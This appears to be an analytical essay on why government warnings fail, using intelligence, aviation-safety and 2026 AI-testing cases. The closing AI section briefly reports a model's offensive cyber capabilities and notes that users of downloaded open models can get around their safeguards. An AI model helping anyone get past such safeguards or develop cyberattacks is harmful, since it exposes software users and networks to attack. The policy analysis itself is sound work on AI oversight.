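Critics can object that "essence" explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Someone might say that the Air Force neglected close air support because its essence was strategic bombing, then cite the neglect as proof of that essence. The same reasoning could be applied to any agency that ignored any warning.

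Ahne and McBrien's paper attributes the American failure to foresee the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 partly to the "organizational essence" of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger wanted to delay peace talks, while the State Department wanted to hurry them because tensions could escalate. He also controlled which intelligence reached Nixon. But Kissinger was one man with a policy, and the paper infers his essence largely from how he pursued it. His belief in delay and Nixon's confidence in him explain just as much.

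To avoid circular reasoning, an investigator needs evidence of the mission that doesn't depend on how the agency handled the warning, such as statements made before the dispute. Cordell Hull, a secretary of state under Roosevelt, said he wanted ambassadors to report events, represent the United States, negotiate, and look after American lives and property. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine from the early missile age said that for the Air Force "the decisive element has always been the aerial delivery system". According to another article in the magazine, the Army's former chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, complained that the Air Force saw the main danger in Soviet air and missile forces. Taylor was a rival, though, and his own account of the danger favoured the Army.

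Agencies can say whatever suits them, so what they reward and pay for is better evidence of what they think they are for. An investigator could check which jobs senior officials held on the way up, what recruits study, and which programmes the agency protects when its budget shrinks. The investigator should then be able to make a testable prediction about which warnings the agency will neglect. If Air Force officers promoted for flying bombers had responded as readily to the Army's complaints about close air support as to reports of new Soviet missiles, Halperin's explanation would have failed.

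Eden's study comes closest to this standard, because the focus on precision bombing existed before there were nuclear fires to leave out. The case against USDA is weaker. Its animal health service had described its mission before the virus reached cattle, which helps, but that description does not show how much weight officials gave to a possible pandemic. Internal papers from the spring of 2024 showing how officials weighed the cost of wider testing against the danger to people would be much better evidence. If officials mentioned only milk prices and exports in those papers, the explanation from mission would be hard to reject.

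## Telling the mechanisms apart, and what the reforms after 2001 changed

More than one explanation usually fits a failed warning. USDA's slow start to milk testing could reflect a narrow mission, fear of upsetting farmers or trouble getting states to cooperate. To choose between them, an investigator needs to know who stopped the warning, what records each motive would leave, and what evidence would count against that motive. The table lists credit and blame separately because they leave different kinds of evidence.

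| Mechanism | Who blocks the warning | Trace in the record | What would count against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The sender | The evidence goes up to a president or minister, but not across to the rival that holds the rest | The sender also keeps it from its own superiors | Give the sender a larger share of the credit |
| Blame | Either side | Vague wording, extra clearances, requests to talk instead of write | Officials warn clearly and reply in writing | Require a written answer, and tolerate honest false alarms |
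| Secrecy rules | The sender, or the agency that owns the secret | A refusal that cites a particular restriction, or a warning without its evidence | Nobody asked for permission to share | Clarify the rules and speed up approval |
| Doubt about the source | The recipient | Objections to the sender's methods or motives | The recipient also does nothing when a source it trusts reports the same thing | Send evidence that the recipient can check |
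| Jurisdiction | Usually the recipient | Objections to the sender's right to raise or handle the problem | The recipient still resists after the sender gives up any role | Settle who is in charge before arguing about the danger |
| Mission | The recipient | No staff, budget or deadline for the problem | The recipient neglects warnings about its favourite work just as often | Assign and fund the task, or give it to another agency |

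The wrong remedy can do harm. Giving senders more credit tempts them to exaggerate, which gives recipients more reason to doubt them. Putting one agency in charge may settle a dispute over jurisdiction, but staff at other agencies may then decide the problem is no longer part of their mission.

### One refusal, two explanations

The NSA's refusal to give the FBI transcripts of Osama bin Laden's satellite telephone calls fits two rows of the table equally well. Sales compared it with a company's refusal to sell to a competitor, but also recounts that the NSA shared the transcripts at first and stopped later, apparently to protect its sources and methods. The FBI's side then planned to build antennas in Palau and on Diego Garcia to pick up the signal itself. It also set up a telephone booth in Kandahar, hoping that jihadists would use it to call home. The NSA gave in and handed over the transcripts.

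If NSA officials wanted credit, they may have given in because the FBI was about to get the calls anyway. If they feared a leak, they may have decided that new antennas and a public telephone booth were more likely to alert bin Laden than a few extra readers were.

An investigator could check whether the NSA gave the transcripts to an agency that was as likely as the FBI to leak them but was not a rival. Even that might not settle the question, because FBI agents prepare cases for trial, where a court may order prosecutors to disclose their evidence. The NSA therefore had a legitimate reason to be more careful with the FBI than with most agencies.

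### What Congress and the president changed

A change in the law can be better evidence of why warnings fail than a single refusal, because it removes one possible cause and leaves the others in place. If secrecy law was the main reason warnings failed before September 2001, later warnings should have got through once Congress changed it.

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, let investigators give intelligence agencies material from criminal wiretaps and from grand juries, which hear evidence in secret to decide whether to charge someone. It also removed the wall between the FBI's intelligence and criminal investigations. Foreign intelligence now had to be only "a significant purpose" of secret surveillance, rather than the primary one, and intelligence officials could consult criminal investigators. A special appeals court upheld these changes in 2002.

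The Homeland Security Act of 2002 required agencies to share information about threats, rather than just allowing them to, but it set no penalty for refusing. It also gave the new Department of Homeland Security the power to demand other agencies' terrorism files. According to Sales, the department had rarely, if ever, used that power.

In August 2004 President Bush ordered the creation of the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together everything the government knew about terrorism. In a separate order that day, he told agencies to share information directly with one another. Later that year the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act gave the NCTC a basis in law and created a director of national intelligence to oversee the agencies. The act also required the president to offer incentives for sharing and to reduce unnecessary requirements for originator approval,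 but did not specify how.

Sales argued that these reforms removed legal barriers but gave officials no reason to share. Sales quotes a 2009 finding by the inspector general for the director of national intelligence that protecting turf "remains a problem" and that agencies faced few consequences for failing to collaborate. The reforms also left most of the classification system in place, including the need-to-know rule, so they were a better test of whether the wall had caused the failures than of whether secrecy in general had.

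### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. His device caught fire instead of exploding and injured him and two other passengers.

Five weeks before Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, his father told officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) decided that they had only enough information to enter him in a general database of terrorist identities, which did not stop him from flying. Several agencies also had fragments of information about the plans of al Qaeda's branch in Yemen and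 about a man now believed to be Abdulmutallab.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Kind of failure | Points on the committee's list |
|---|---|
| Reports did not reach people who could have used them (4) | The CIA did not send reports to all the right offices within the CIA. It sent a key report to other agencies only after the attack. A wrongly configured computer profile hid reports from an FBI analyst. The NSA did not submit a partly identified man for the database or a watchlist. |
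| People did not search for or connect the reports (6) | A CIA regional division did not search other databases. A CIA counterterrorism office ran too narrow a name search. The CIA's counterterrorism analysts did not connect the reports, and neither did the NCTC's. The NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research. Analysts did not connect reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab, or make sure that others received them. |
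| Officials did not act, or were looking elsewhere (4) | The State Department did not revoke his visa. Nobody put him on a watchlist. The NSA did not pursue some chances to collect intelligence. Analysts concentrated on threats to Americans in Yemen. |

Only four of the 14 points are mainly failures to share, and two of those happened inside a single agency. The committee found that nobody had intended to limit access to the CIA reports. Its public summary does not explain why the key report went out late, but it recommends that temporary postings no longer delay such work, which suggests that somebody's temporary posting caused the delay.

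The late report might have helped Yemen specialists at other agencies, but analysts at the CIA and the NCTC already had access to all the relevant information. The White House (2010) concluded that the old barriers to sharing had "largely been overcome" and that analysts had failed to connect the information they had. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, told the Senate much the same, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Kean and Hamilton were not neutral, since their commission had recommended creating the NCTC, and neither was John Brennan, who led the White House review and had been the center's first acting director. But most of the committee's 14 points support their conclusion.

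In an essay published that January, Sales called the case a failure of information sharing and blamed competition for influence and turf. His example of possible turf protection was the FBI's apparent decision to seek criminal charges without consulting the NCTC or the director of national intelligence. Because that decision came after the attack, it cannot explain what analysts missed in November. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, had a better argument against the claim that this failure was unlike those of 2001. They pointed out that inquiries into the 2001 attacks had also found poor technology and confusion over who was in charge.

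Two agencies had the evidence and neither recognised the threat, so by the same-evidence test the boundary between agencies was not the main obstacle. Mission is a more likely explanation. The law made the NCTC the main agency for analysing terrorism, but its managers concentrated on broad assessments for policymakers and made nobody responsible for tracking every threat. The NCTC told the committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting the dots. Noise probably mattered too, as intelligence officials said the reports about Abdulmutallab were among thousands and other threats had seemed more pressing.

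The wall may still have done harm. If the White House was right, sharing improved after the law changed, but a different weakness then nearly let a bomber succeed.

### Why shared reports may not add up to a warning

The way an agency sorts its reports can decide whether it issues a warning, even if everyone is honest and nobody keeps secrets. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *Implementing Change*, repeats an example by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond. Nine analysts each follow one type of terrorist group in one region and report whether it is becoming more active:

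| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groups linked to Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other groups | Yes | No | No |

A bureau chief reports concern to the director only if at least two of the bureau's three analysts are worried, and the director warns the president only if at least two of the three chiefs report concern. If the bureaus are organized by region, only region A's chief reports concern, so the president gets no warning. If they are organized by type of group, the chiefs for al Qaeda and Iran both report concern, and the director warns the president.

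Another of their examples shows that sharing conclusions without the figures behind them can mislead. One bureau finds that 10 of 50 al Qaeda groups and none of 10 Iranian groups are planning attacks. Another finds that all 10 of its al Qaeda groups and 40 of its 50 Iranian groups are. Both report that the al Qaeda groups are more likely to attack. Yet in the combined figures, 20 of 60 al Qaeda groups are planning attacks, compared with 40 of 60 Iranian groups. If two agencies removed such figures to protect their sources, a recipient might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

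### Sales's remedies

Sales wanted to change what agencies and their staff gain by sharing. One set of remedies would treat intelligence less like a trade secret and more like a patent or a copyright. An agency would have to either publish its information in some form before claiming protection for it, or license it for compensation to any agency that wanted it.

In the worked example, agency A would share if a licensing rule raised its portion of the credit from a quarter to just over half. But if A's officials also counted B's credit as their own loss, the rule would have to give A so much of it that B might no longer think the work worth doing.

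Sales also suggested borrowing from competition law. A central regulator could punish agencies that refused to share information, agencies could bring cases against one another, and the government could make it easier for other agencies to enter the field. The regulator would have the difficulty Moynihan described, since it could not punish an agency for hiding a file if the regulator did not know the file existed.

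Other remedies apply to individuals. In the 1990s an FBI supervisor warned that sharing information could be a "career stopper". Sales proposed promotions, good assignments and cash for officials who routinely share, and demotion or dismissal for those who hoard. He also proposed judging analysts partly by how often others cite their reports, because colleagues cannot cite a report they have never seen. Counting citations might work, but it would also reward the gripping headlines that already help items get into the president's daily brief.

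These incentives would have made little difference to flight 253, because the analysts who missed the threat already had the reports. A reward for finding links between reports might have helped more than a reward for sending them.

### A legal duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigates accidents and recommends how to prevent similar ones, but it cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the secretary of transportation must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all. The secretary must give a timetable for what the department accepts and reasons for what it refuses, and the NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2*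 (2026) allows only 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on those still open.

Agencies and companies adopt most of these recommendations. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reports a success rate of almost 82% for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. According to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fact sheet described by Flying, the two agencies agreed on a course of action about 80% of the time. The FAA's record looks slightly worse in InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, which analyzed 1,396 recommendations made to the FAA over 25 years. The NTSB had marked nearly a quarter of them as ending in unacceptable action, or had replaced them after a later crash.

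It is less clear that the duty to answer produces the agreement. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB closed 33 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies that year and judged the outcome acceptable in 27 cases, or 82%. For all other recipients, such as companies, states and the Coast Guard, the figure was 86 out of 92, or 93%, although this law does not require them to reply. The comparison covers only one year, and writing a national regulation is usually harder than changing a company's manual. The 82% also makes the department's record look better than it is, because it leaves out another 186 recommendations to its agencies that were still open after replies the NTSB considered unacceptable.

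The NTSB has other advantages as a source of warnings. It does not regulate transport, so the FAA gives up no authority by agreeing with it. Its recommendations usually follow an accident, which makes the danger hard to dismiss.

Even so, an agency can reply to a warning and still reject it. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy (2026) told Congress that the NTSB had asked the FAA in 2021, following a collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, to require air tour operators in busy areas to install equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB repeated the request in October 2023. In November 2024 the FAA replied that existing requirements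 "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety".

The rule the FAA refused would not have applied to the jet, because it belonged to an airline. A wider rule might have helped. In an NTSB simulation, a system using this equipment alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The crew's actual system alerted them about 20 seconds before, without indicating where to look.

The FAA had received a more direct warning from its own controllers. After a helicopter and a jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the nearby stretch of the helicopter route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers did not explain why nothing was done. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for dangers on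 the ground.

Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times. The FAA had the data but had not used them to track such encounters, and the Army had not asked for them. Better sharing might have alerted the Army. But FAA managers had neglected their own controllers' proposals, so by the same-evidence test, rivalry was not the main obstacle. The legal duty to reply did not cover those proposals either.

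The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. On 11 March 2025, after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that stretch of the route whenever airplanes were using the runway it passed, and three days later the FAA removed it from the charts altogether. Other changes have been slower. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, and six months later its chair said "we are no closer today" to fixing many of the problems.

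As the worked example showed, a written record makes it riskier for officials to do nothing. But officials who sincerely think the existing rules are good enough can say so in writing without much fear.

### The case for rivals

Merging rival agencies would remove the boundary between them, but it might lose more warnings than it saved. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication makes government more reliable, just as a second engine makes an aircraft more reliable. If two agencies each miss 40% of real threats, and their misses are independent, only 16% of threats will be missed by both. Bendor later developed the argument in a study of rival public transport agencies.

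However, the failures have to be independent. The government had deliberately given the CIA and the NCTC overlapping work, but both missed Abdulmutallab, partly because both were concentrating on Yemen. Suppose each agency misses 40% of threats, including the same 30% because of a shared cause like this. If their other misses are independent, together they miss about 31%, so the second agency adds much less protection than it would if all their failures were independent. Rivals that sort their reports differently, as in Bendor and Hammond's example, are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

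Duplication also produces more false alarms. With the error rates used earlier, an alarm from one honest agency means a 10% chance of a real threat. If B responds whenever either of two agencies raises an alarm, the chance falls to about 5.5%, which barely justifies spending the 50. With three agencies it falls to 3.9%, too low to justify a response. But if B waits until two of the three agree, the chance rises to 55%, and B misses only about 2% of real threats. Rivals are therefore most useful when B hears from all of them, including those that found nothing.

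Competing agencies can also preserve disagreement. Before the Iraq war, analysts at the Energy and State Departments could record their doubts about the aluminium tubes because they did not work for the CIA. In a single agency, managers might have settled the argument and sent the president one view. The dissent did not prevent the mistake, but it gave readers a chance to notice the error.

Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote about intelligence reform, questioned whether a lack of sharing was the problem. In a 2005 book that Sales quotes, he argued that the 9/11 Commission had identified "no current impediments" to the flow of information about Islamist terrorism among the agencies. In a 2006 book, he also worried that sending information through a central body would delay or garble it. Flight 253 supports Posner's doubt better than it supports Sales's theory, although Sales also cites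 the 2006 book for the remark that sharing was "going nowhere".

Competition has less effect on agencies than on companies. Zegart points out that it can sharpen analysis and guard against groupthink, but agencies hardly ever go out of business, so bad practices survive alongside good ones. After flight 253, Chambliss and Burr called overlapping analysis a valuable check but thought one agency still had to have final responsibility. A government can have both if it names a lead agency and lets the others continue to analyse the same intelligence.

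### The warnings that nobody investigates

Most evidence about failed warnings comes from inquiries, and governments seldom order an inquiry into a warning that worked. Flight 253 alone led to a White House review, a Senate report and a study by a panel of four current and former security officials. The study, ODNI's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence*, opens with Kean's remark that the bomber "did us a favor". The White House review mentions that analysts had helped prevent attacks many times, and that the public would never hear about many of these successes.

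Judging agencies only by investigations of disasters makes them look worse than they are. Suppose agency A sends agency B a hundred warnings, ten of which are about real threats. B acts on 80 of them, including eight of the ten. Two disasters follow, and each time investigators find that B had a warning and did nothing. Anyone who read only the investigators' reports would think that B ignored every warning it received.

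Inquiries also cannot show how much rivalry matters, because that requires comparing how often warnings succeed between rival agencies with how often they succeed between agencies that do not compete. The NTSB's public database is unusual because it records both the recommendations that recipients adopted and those they refused. Intelligence agencies could keep a similar register in secret. The White House review after flight 253 called for a similar process, which would track reports of serious threats and hold agencies accountable for following up every lead.

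## The 2026 dispute over which United States agency tests advanced AI models

In 2026, officials in the United States government disagreed over which agency should test the most advanced AI models. Unlike the failures before the 2001 attacks and flight 253, the dispute did not end in a disaster, so hindsight is less likely to distort judgments about it. But no inquiry has examined the files. Only a few documents are public, and most accounts of what officials wanted come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

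The dispute was over who would produce warnings about AI and who could release them. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused any specific warning to fail.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small testing office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its main competitor for the role of testing advanced AI models was the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

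### Who received Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations so they could fix their own systems first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing two anonymous sources, that CISA was not one of them. The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

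There is no sign that a rival agency blocked CISA's access to Mythos, although competition for credit or jurisdiction could explain why CISA had none. Anthropic chose who received the model, and one of its officials said the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. CISA therefore had a warning but could not check it by running the model.

CISA's own weakness is a more likely explanation. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, had no permanent director and had never replaced its chief AI officer. A source familiar with President Trump's thinking said he still associated CISA with its former director's claim that the 2020 election, which Trump lost, had been exceptionally secure.

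The NSA had Anthropic's Mythos model despite a dispute between the company and the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos anyway. Officials who distrust a supplier may still want a product they can test themselves.

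The quarrel may also have led to the removal of CAISI's director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over the centre in April and lost the job four days later. Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. This resembles doubt about a source, since officials could reasonably have worried that Burns would favour his former employer, but they could have dealt with that by keeping him away from tests of Anthropic's models.

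### The agreements that disappeared

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests would take place in classified environments and include models with reduced or no safeguards, to show what they could do without them. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson told Axios were continuing (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

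Three days later the announcement was gone from CAISI's website. According to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, CAISI staff received an order to take it down, with no explanation. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record.

Officials were also discussing which other agencies could run the testing. The White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that his office had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Two anonymous people described a sharp split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role, according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more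 sway*. One person used the term "knife fight" for the struggle between Commerce officials and national security aides.

These accounts fit the explanation from jurisdiction well. AI testing was what Downs would have called no-man's-land, and CAISI strengthened its claim to that work by announcing agreements with three large companies. An official who wanted another agency to do the testing had a reason to remove the announcement.

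The removal could also have been ordinary message control. Trump was about to visit China, and the White House had not settled its policy. That week his aides had to play down an economic adviser's suggestion that AI models might go through a process like the one for approving drugs. If the White House wanted silence until the president decided, it might have removed the page no matter which agency had posted it. Two of Transformer's sources said the testing itself continued.

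There was also a good argument for involving the intelligence agencies, which have deep expertise in cybersecurity and AI (Uren, 2026). But AI companies also worry about models helping people make biological and chemical weapons, which Uren notes is not the NSA's speciality. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* therefore concludes that intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not be in charge of it. Secrecy did not require a new tester either, because CAISI's agreements already allowed classified tests.

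### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which is the best evidence of how the contest came out. Section 3 divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and design a voluntary framework for early government access | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through the director of NIST |
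| Set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Defense Department officials |

Commerce therefore has a right to give its views on the tests and the framework, but the three lead agencies can overrule it. The NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold, and the order does not mention CAISI.

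The NSA director's power is limited. He sets the threshold, which in effect determines which models count, but the order does not specify who will apply it to a particular model. Developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using section 3 to create a compulsory licence. Those that do take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

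The wording is also unclear about who can release the results. Under one sentence, the agencies must determine the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, because the agencies must determine it. But a senator who later wrote to the White House read it as also letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate, which would give the NSA control over the release of these assessments as well as the definition.

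The order fits the explanation from jurisdiction, since it gives the leading role to agencies outside Commerce, which already had a testing office. The NSA's expertise also explains much of the order, because the tests cover only cyber capabilities and the NSA knows more about breaking into computers than almost any other part of the government. Expertise is a weaker explanation for why the Treasury leads and Commerce only advises. The Treasury oversees banks, which have much to fear from hackers, but it has no comparable testing office. The Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and for Cairncross.

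Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements, but nothing in the order would bring it to the three lead agencies' attention.

Section 5 protects authority that the law grants to existing agencies, but this does little for CAISI because, as Transformer points out, no law sets out its responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work, such as developing the tests, and with what resources. CAISI might still do much of that work, and Transformer mentions reports that it would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

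### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, adds that CAISI was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

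If that account is right, CAISI could still warn the NSA during the halt, but it could not warn people it did not know needed the information, such as the managers of a hospital's computer network or researchers looking for the same flaw in another model. An agency can send a private warning only if it knows who needs it, as the CIA's cables about Hazmi and Mihdhar showed.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and, "to the extent possible", to let CAISI publish. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models by publishing flaws in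 DeepSeek's models. Budd was responding to press reports, so his letter does not independently confirm the halt.

Secrecy and jurisdiction could both explain the order to stop. The government was about to classify its own cyber tests, and CAISI's reports might have revealed similar results. The reports might also have contradicted the new group's conclusions or drawn attention away from it.

Publishing can be dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a full test report would prevent 80 units of loss, because everyone with vulnerable software could read it, but has a 20% chance of showing attackers a technique that would cause 300 units of loss. The expected net benefit is 80 − 60 = 20. Sending the report privately to the largest companies and agencies might prevent only 50 units of loss, but with a 2% chance of a leak the expected net benefit is 50 − 6 = 44, so an official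 who cared only about the public would keep the report private.

As a third choice, that official could publish the conclusions and leave out the technique. If this prevented 65 units of loss and had a 3% chance of helping attackers, the net benefit would be 65 − 9 = 56. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to edit CAISI's reports, but a weaker reason to stop all of them.

On 17 July, despite the halt, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. Publishing these weaknesses probably helped attackers little, because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Details of a weakness in an American model that is not yet public could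 be much more useful to an attacker.

The exception is consistent with concern about danger, but it also suits officials who would rather publicise flaws in Chinese models than in American ones. Releasing a summary of an American model's capabilities, without any attack techniques, would help show which explanation is right. If officials refused to release even that, danger would be a weak reason for the refusal.

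The halt also lasted longer than its reported purpose seemed to require. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, but in November the Associated Press was still saying that CAISI's successor had stopped publishing its research.

### Losing and gaining access in June

CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, according to people who spoke to DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). It still had no clear guidance from the White House. Technology leaders at other agencies had the same complaint, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported that month (2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Some officials suggested that CISA should coordinate Mythos scans of federal networks (Washington Technology, 2026, *White House discussions are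 weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). By July CISA was using the model to look for flaws in federal code, three sources told Reuters, as relayed by Paganini (2026, *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*). If a rival had been trying to keep Mythos from CISA, it failed within about two months, and disorganisation explains the delay at least as well as rivalry does.

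Parts of the NSA then lost access to a newer model. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or letting any foreign person use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off the newest versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers.

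Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two anonymous people. One said some analysts had learned they would lose Mythos, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A separate official said the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had also lost access.

Commerce's letter was aimed at foreign users, and the NSA seems to have lost access only because Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone. This suggests that Commerce was not taking revenge on the NSA for winning control of the threshold ten days earlier. In one of the few on-the-record accounts of the episode, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). A review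 would have given the Defense Department a chance to explain how the letter might affect the NSA.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible cause. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's position that Anthropic's own conduct led to the export controls. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that by late June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations.

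This episode comes closest to showing one agency's evidence being discounted, though the evidence may have been reassuring. When asked whether his bureau had analysed the models, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline but had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested both the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

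If CAISI had already reached that view when Lutnick signed the letter, the officials behind the letter either gave its evidence too little weight or had other reasons to act. This would resemble the CIA's treatment of the Energy Department's evidence about the aluminium tubes, although CAISI and Lutnick belonged to the same department. But CAISI may have formed its view afterwards, and Anthropic had an interest in reporting that view favourably. If CAISI had published a dated report, it could have shown what the agency concluded and when.

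Secrecy also made a more alarming claim hard to check. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A journalist at the Economist later reported, citing an unnamed US official, that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA had been describing an authorised test of its internal networks. Even an authorised break-in could be a serious warning, but outsiders could not see the results and had to rely on one of these two accounts.

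### A framework that few people can read

Fall resigned from CAISI in July, after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, which is plausible given how suddenly he had replaced Burns. CAISI had no permanent leader to argue for it while the White House finished the framework.

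On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not publish it. The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official defended the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying the administration did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework may contain commercial details that companies want to protect, but a developer that had not seen it could not tell what information the government wanted or from whom.

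The next day Axios described some of the contents, again citing anonymous sources. Officials from various parts of the administration would review each model, so no single office or agency would be in charge. The NSA may have won less than the order suggested. The arrangement could also reflect that no agency has all the necessary expertise. Officials who share a decision also share the blame for it, which may make them slower to act on a bad result, as the split of 60 units among three agencies showed.

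The framework excludes open models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. That leaves an important group of models for CAISI to assess, if it can publish what it finds.

But in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Downs would expect this of an expanding agency. An agency that has to set a threshold also has a practical reason to look at models on both sides of it.

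### CAISSI and the White House

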